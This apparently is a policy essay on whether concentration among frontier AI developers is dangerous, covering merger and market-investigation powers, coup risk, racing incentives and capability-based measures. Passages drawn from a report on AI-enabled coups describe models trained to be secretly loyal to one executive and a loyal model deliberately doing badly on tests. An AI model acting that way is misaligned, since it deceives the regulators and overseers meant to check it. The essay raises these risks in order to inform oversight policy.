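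On 9 September 2026 the EU's General Court made it easier to challenge deals that barely change market shares, by upholding the Commission's ban on Booking's purchase of Etraveli, a flight-booking company. Booking already had 60 to 70 percent of online hotel bookings through travel agencies, and the deal might have added only a few tenths of a percentage point. The court accepted that a merger can be unlawful if it makes an already weak competitive structure harder to escape, as Mondaq's *A Few Tenths Of A Per Cent Was Enough* explains. Booking had until November to appeal on points of law. The reasoning could help an authority dealing with a dominant company such as Nvidia, but nobody has yet applied it to a group of companies.

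Some countries have changed their own merger rules to catch more deals that fall below the usual turnover thresholds. Germany and Austria can review expensive purchases of companies with little revenue if the target does substantial business there. After a sector inquiry, Germany's Bundeskartellamt can also require companies to report much smaller deals for three years. In the UK, the CMA can review a deal if one company has at least a 33 percent share of some category of goods or services and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has a link to the UK. Nvidia would probably meet the share and turnover conditions through its chips.

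### Comparing the routes

The following table compares the powers by what an authority has to establish and how long it takes. The times exclude appeals.

| Route | Must it define a market? | Is there a share threshold? | Can it reach several firms at once? | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK market investigation | Yes, though the boundary can be loose | No | Yes | Up to three years or more, including the market study |
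| German section 32f | It must identify the affected markets | No | Yes | About three years: 18 months for the inquiry and 18 for the order |
| Telecoms rules | Yes | Not for joint power | Yes, if they jointly hold significant market power | New analysis every five years |
| EU gatekeeper designation | No | No, but size and user thresholds | No, though cases can run in parallel | 45 working days above the thresholds, otherwise about a year; then six months to comply |
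| UK strategic market status | No, only a digital activity | No, but a turnover threshold | No, though cases can run in parallel | Nine months, or up to 12; longer for each requirement |
| EU merger control | Usually | No, but turnover thresholds | Only the merging firms | 25 working days, or roughly six months or more for an in-depth review |

Three developers with similar shares, no mergers and no ties to one another could therefore face action as a group mainly in the UK and Germany. An order in either country would cover only competition there. But developers mostly sell the same models on the same terms everywhere, so they might find it simpler to change a training ban worldwide than to keep a separate version for British or German customers.

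## When a combined share is unsafe for reasons other than price

Market investigations, gatekeeper rules and merger control exist mainly to make markets work better for customers. But a few AI developers could compete hard, cut their prices every year and still hold capabilities that a government would not want in so few private hands. People who call a combined share unsafe may mean any of three things:

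- **Power over prices and quality.** Customers pay more or get a worse product because they have nowhere better to go.
- **Power over politics and security.** A developer, or a few people inside one, can influence laws, public debate or armed force, and nobody else can check them.
- **Dependence on a few points of failure.** One accident, cyberattack or design flaw can stop or mislead a large part of the economy, even if nobody intends harm.

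A share of sales is reasonable evidence of power over prices. It says much less about political power or fragility.

### How market power could spread

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, saw fierce competition among AI developers at the time, sixteen of which had produced models better than the original GPT-4. But they expected strong pressure towards concentration because the cost of training the best models was rising fast. Unless the market grows as quickly as that cost, it can support fewer developers. Developers might lose money for years until most give up and the survivors can raise their prices, as happened with many online platforms.

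Korinek and Vipra also describe an effect that online platforms did not have. A developer with a better internal model than its competitors can use it to build the next one faster, so its lead grows with each generation if progress does not become harder too quickly. In the extreme case, where AI could do any work that people do, the market for AI models would be the whole economy, and the companies controlling it would have power well beyond business. Korinek and Vipra call this scenario speculative, but they think it gives competition policy a second purpose, which is to prevent too much concentration of power.

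The legal scholars Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, describe a harm that prices may not reveal. A company that controls several linked products can decide who enters, what they pay and which data they receive. It can also favour inventions that support its own business and suppress those that threaten it. Customers would still see new products every year, so an authority that looked only at prices and release dates might conclude that competition was working.

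*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) connects concentration to democracy in two ways. Large companies and wealthy people influence politics more than others do, including on subjects outside their own industry, such as taxes. And if most people get their information from a few models, the companies that make them can influence what the public discusses.

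The lobbying argument depends on a company's wealth, so it applies equally to a rich company with a tiny share of AI. The argument about information is more specific to AI, and competition would not fully prevent the harm it describes. Three developers could compete for every customer while their chatbots all gave the same slanted account of a tax reform. To measure this danger, an authority would count the people who rely on each model for news and advice, because revenue does not show how many do.

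Narechania and Sitaraman prefer rules set in advance to antitrust cases, which come after the damage, take years and deal with one company at a time. Private lawsuits may not make up for these weaknesses, because a developer that depends on another company's cloud or chips has good reason not to sue it. Anthropic, for example, buys computing power from three of its own investors. Narechania and Sitaraman's alternatives include separating layers of the industry, requiring equal treatment of customers and offering publicly owned computing power.

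They also argue that the industry's structure is stable enough to regulate now, although the technology is changing quickly. This is convincing for chips and cloud computing, where the same few companies have led for years. It is less convincing for models, since Du estimates that OpenAI's share roughly halved in three years.

### The danger of a coup

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers a much more extreme abuse of power. Anyone who wants to overthrow a government today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and their ability to refuse protects established democracies. If AI systems did much of their work, whoever controlled those systems would need to persuade far fewer people. A small force can be enough. In 1967, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin.

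Davidson and his colleagues expect power to concentrate in fewer AI projects and in fewer people within each project. Fewer organisations will be able to afford the largest training runs, the first to automate AI research may pull far ahead, and governments may merge projects for security reasons. Inside a project, executives may keep the strongest capabilities for themselves. Once AI systems can do the research, the company needs fewer human researchers. With fewer people to notice and object, an executive could train models to be secretly loyal to one person, and later models could inherit that loyalty.

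They consider a single leading project more dangerous than a few, because nobody outside it would have the skill to check its systems for hidden loyalties, and the army and government would depend on one supplier. *AI Centralization and the One Ring*, an online essay, likewise argues that having several projects could relieve much of the concern.

The argument depends heavily on how far the leader gets ahead. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that, in the four months after AI research becomes fully automatic, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. A competitor four months behind could not check the leader in that case, but probably could if progress stays closer to its present speed. The estimate is one researcher's judgment about something that has not happened. The report also lists trends in the other direction, including the growing number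 of organisations with models near the frontier and the falling cost of copying a given capability, but treats them as weaker.

A combined share is a poor guide to the danger that a developer, or someone inside one, could carry out a plot undetected. Three independent developers with 91 percent of chatbot use between them could watch one another, while a single developer with the same share would have no rival of similar ability to watch it. Even if the three tacitly colluded on prices, they might still expose a rival's plot. Market shares also don't measure concentration of control inside a company. A developer that replaces a thousand researchers with AI systems controlled by its chief executive may have the same share the next day.

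### What fundamental rights add

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) considers more ordinary effects on people in the EU. A company that controls important AI services can decide, through its terms and technical design, what research customers may do, how long it keeps their data and when it closes an account. Marciniak calls this private governance. He sees the greatest risk to rights when people need the service, cannot easily replace the provider, cannot see how it makes decisions and have no effective way to appeal.

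Suppose every hospital in a region uses the same AI system to decide which patients to see first. Its large share may cause little trouble if doctors can inspect its reasoning and patients can ask a person to reconsider. But if the hospitals cannot explain the ranking or change suppliers, patients may have no real remedy, even when the system is accurate and cheap.

University researchers without enough computing power may be unable to test developers' claims about their best models, even though the law protects their freedom to try.

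Marciniak says that concentration does not in itself violate anyone's rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, so a person generally cannot sue an AI developer just for having too large a share. His argument therefore supports rights to explanation and appeal, easier switching, and public research capacity more than it supports a limit on market share.

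### Dependence on a few points of failure

Narechania and Sitaraman give examples of harm that could occur without anyone abusing their power. A war or storm could stop a chip factory that most of the industry needs. A cyberattack on one cloud company could shut down dozens of AI applications, and customers could not quickly restart them elsewhere if the systems were incompatible. A flaw in a widely used medical model could lead doctors in many hospitals to make the same wrong diagnosis.

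Counting developers can hide this kind of dependence when the developers share a supplier. Suppose a bank uses one AI model and keeps a second as a backup, and each is unavailable 1 percent of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both are down only 0.01 percent of the time, or less than an hour a year. But if half of each model's failures come from outages at a cloud company they share, both are down about 0.5 percent of the time, or nearly two days a year.

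An authority concerned about outages should ask how many hospitals, banks or power companies would lose service if one component failed, and how long they would need to switch. Ten developers that all use the same data centres could pose a greater risk than two developers whose customers can switch within minutes. Breaking up a dominant developer would not help if both halves stayed with the same cloud company.

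### Why fewer developers might be safer

The opposing argument is that racing is dangerous. A developer that tests its model for another three months may lose customers to a competitor that releases sooner. Korinek and Vipra acknowledge that competition may encourage developers to neglect safety research, and that governments may have to accept less competition if AI becomes dangerous enough. In its charter, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes, OpenAI says it is concerned about a race late in AI development that leaves no time for precautions.

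Suppose a rushed release adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cost the industry $100 billion, for an expected cost of $1 billion. Each developer bears $500 million of that if the industry consists of two equal developers, and $200 million if it consists of five. A developer that gains $300 million by rushing would therefore hold back in the industry of two but not in the industry of five.

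*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds a fuller model, in which developers also compete for a commercial prize. Each developer's incentive to hurry increases with the number of developers. In the main version, the probability of a catastrophe is 75 percent if developers race. It falls to 4.1 percent if they all follow one rule, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, but only to 53.6 percent if every developer must instead spend a quarter of its compute on safety.

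These are not forecasts, because they depend on assumptions such as racing developers putting half of their compute into research. The large improvement comes from giving the developers a common rule, not from reducing their number, so a government that could enforce such a rule on ten developers would have less reason to want only three.

Even two developers may race each other to advance AI capabilities. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that both lose all future profits if a disaster happens. The danger grows as capabilities move further ahead of safety research. The firms can sustain a slower pace more easily when safety research progresses faster, the danger is greater, or they are more patient. But under some assumptions about how firms value future profits, both race forever, and this can happen even when safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities.

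The two firms can hold back if each expects that speeding up would make the other speed up too. Tacit collusion on prices is modeled the same way. This is a problem for competition authorities, because a few developers that can restrain one another for safety might also do so to protect their profits. The purpose test in the proposed antitrust exemption would have to distinguish between these motives.

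A more practical argument for having few developers is that supervising them takes fewer people. If checking one developer took 20 specialists, checking three would take 60 and checking all 47 language-model developers in the OECD's count would take 940, though a regulator could leave out most of the 47 because they are nowhere near the frontier. But having too few developers also makes supervision harder, because regulators learn what is possible partly by comparing companies' precautions.

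The most complete form of concentration is a single project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between private companies and the United States and its allies. The partnership could eventually carry out most or all of the largest training runs, while companies outside it built smaller models. The paper acknowledges that this might reduce the number of projects from about four to one, and that the partnership would be more bureaucratic than a market.

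In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Forethought, the research organisation that also published the report on coups, tentatively opposes such a merger because it would concentrate power. A single project would remove the race among Western developers, but it might make China race harder or try to slow the United States down. Forethought considers the overall effect very unclear.

### The danger of spreading capability

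Measures that weaken the leading developers can also put dangerous systems in more hands. Korinek and Vipra discuss requiring leading developers to share research results, giving outsiders quick access to their best tools and encouraging open-weight models, all of which would help competitors catch up. But if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, releasing its parameters would be irreversible, because people would already have copies.

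Splitting a developer in two would have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Both new companies would probably want the strongest model, so two organisations would have to protect it. If each holder of a dangerous model had an independent 5 percent chance of having it stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 10 percent with two holders and 23 percent with five.

However, Forethought points out that a central project might have better security but also provoke larger and earlier attacks. If those attacks raised the chance of theft from 5 to 20 percent, one central project would be almost as insecure as five ordinary ones.

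Davidson and his colleagues suggest a compromise in which developers share their strongest systems with several carefully chosen organisations instead of the public, and governments buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers. Another developer, a court's technical staff or a legislature could then check the leader without everyone having the model. But the developer or the government would choose who receives access, and an executive or president planning to abuse power would have a strong incentive to choose allies.

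### Measuring capability instead of sales

If the concern is what a few developers can do, an authority could measure capability directly. One option is each developer's share of the compute used for the largest training runs in the past year. This avoids counting free users or deciding whether a chatbot competes with a search engine. But the authority would have to set a minimum size for the runs it counts. If the minimum is high enough, the three leading developers will have a combined share of 100 percent almost by definition.

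A developer's share of compute is also a better guide to whether it can reach the next level of capability than to whether it already has a dangerous one. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, the compute needed to train a model of a given quality falls by a factor of about three each year, or about nine over two years. A developer with a ninth of today's leading compute budget might therefore match today's best model in two years, though the leader would have better models by then.

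Another option is to count the independent developers whose best model is no more than a set number of months behind the leader. Under a three-month window, a developer would count if its best released model scored at least as well as the best model anyone had released by three months earlier.

The top Epoch AI score rose from about 156 in early February to 158 in April 2026, or roughly one point a month. A one-point gap therefore represents about a month of progress, though this conversion is crude because it uses only two dates.

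| Developer | Position in April 2026 | Rough lag | Three-month window | Six-month window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In the lead | None | In | In |
| Anthropic | About 2 points behind with its February model | At most 2 months | In | In |
| Meta | About 3 points behind | 3 months | Borderline | In |
| Google | Had led until December 2025 | At most 4 months | Unclear | In |
| Best Chinese developer | 4 to 14 months behind since 2023 | 7 months on average | Out | Probably out |
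| xAI | 9 points behind | 9 months | Out | Out |

The three-month window contains at least two developers and perhaps four. The six-month window contains four, and perhaps a fifth if the Chinese developers were unusually close to the leader. If a law called for action whenever fewer than four developers were near the frontier, the authority might have a case with the three-month window but would have none with the six-month window.

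The data don't show which window is right. That depends on how much harm the leader could do before the others caught up. Three months might be too long for a model that could break into most computer systems, while two years might be short enough for one that writes better advertisements. If AI research speeds up sharply, as Davidson thinks possible, the same window would allow a much larger difference in capability. An authority could use a fixed gap in test scores instead, but it would then have to decide how large a gap is dangerous.

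The count also depends on what "independent" means. Google owns part of Anthropic, so an authority might count the two as one and find only three developers in the six-month window. Microsoft has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. If any investment link were enough to count developers as one, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would form a single group, and Meta would be the only other developer in the window. That test would be too strict, since these investors have little say over Anthropic. But an authority worried about shared points of failure might reasonably group developers by cloud provider, regardless of who owns them.

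A third possible test is who controls the strongest models, including unreleased ones. Unreleased models may matter little for defining a market but could matter a great deal for security. Suppose that in April 2026 Anthropic had an internal model three points better than OpenAI's released one, and no other developer had anything better than its released model. Everyone else would be three months further behind. OpenAI would be on the edge of the three-month window, Meta would be on the edge of the six-month window, and Google might be outside both.

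Regulators would need access to unreleased models to apply this test. Developers could hide a model's ability by leaving it out of tests, and Davidson and his colleagues add that a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly in them. Regulators would therefore need computing records and their own testers, as well as the developers' reports. They would also have to protect what they learned, since a list of the strongest secret models would be valuable to thieves.

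### Safety laws choose developers one at a time

AI safety laws already use measures of size, but apply them to each developer separately. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The model's developer must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model does not pose such a risk, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

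California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its strictest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries give officials some information about unreleased systems.

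Both laws identify companies that may be dangerous on their own. A developer has the same duties whether it has two competitors or 20, and neither law limits the share of compute, models or researchers that several developers may hold together. The revenue condition may also leave out a small company with an exceptionally capable model, and that company could be the more serious danger if the concern is misuse.

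The compute thresholds also become less accurate as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train now would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below the EU threshold. Officials could lower the thresholds, but lower thresholds would cover more developers whose models are far behind the frontier.

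Governments have tried numerical limits on what a group may hold, though for a different purpose. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that capped the AI chips most countries could import through 2027. Under the basic allowance, all buyers in a country could together import the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and approved companies could import more. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule. The cap was meant to keep advanced computing power in the United States and among its close allies, so it would not have limited the combined share of the leading American developers.
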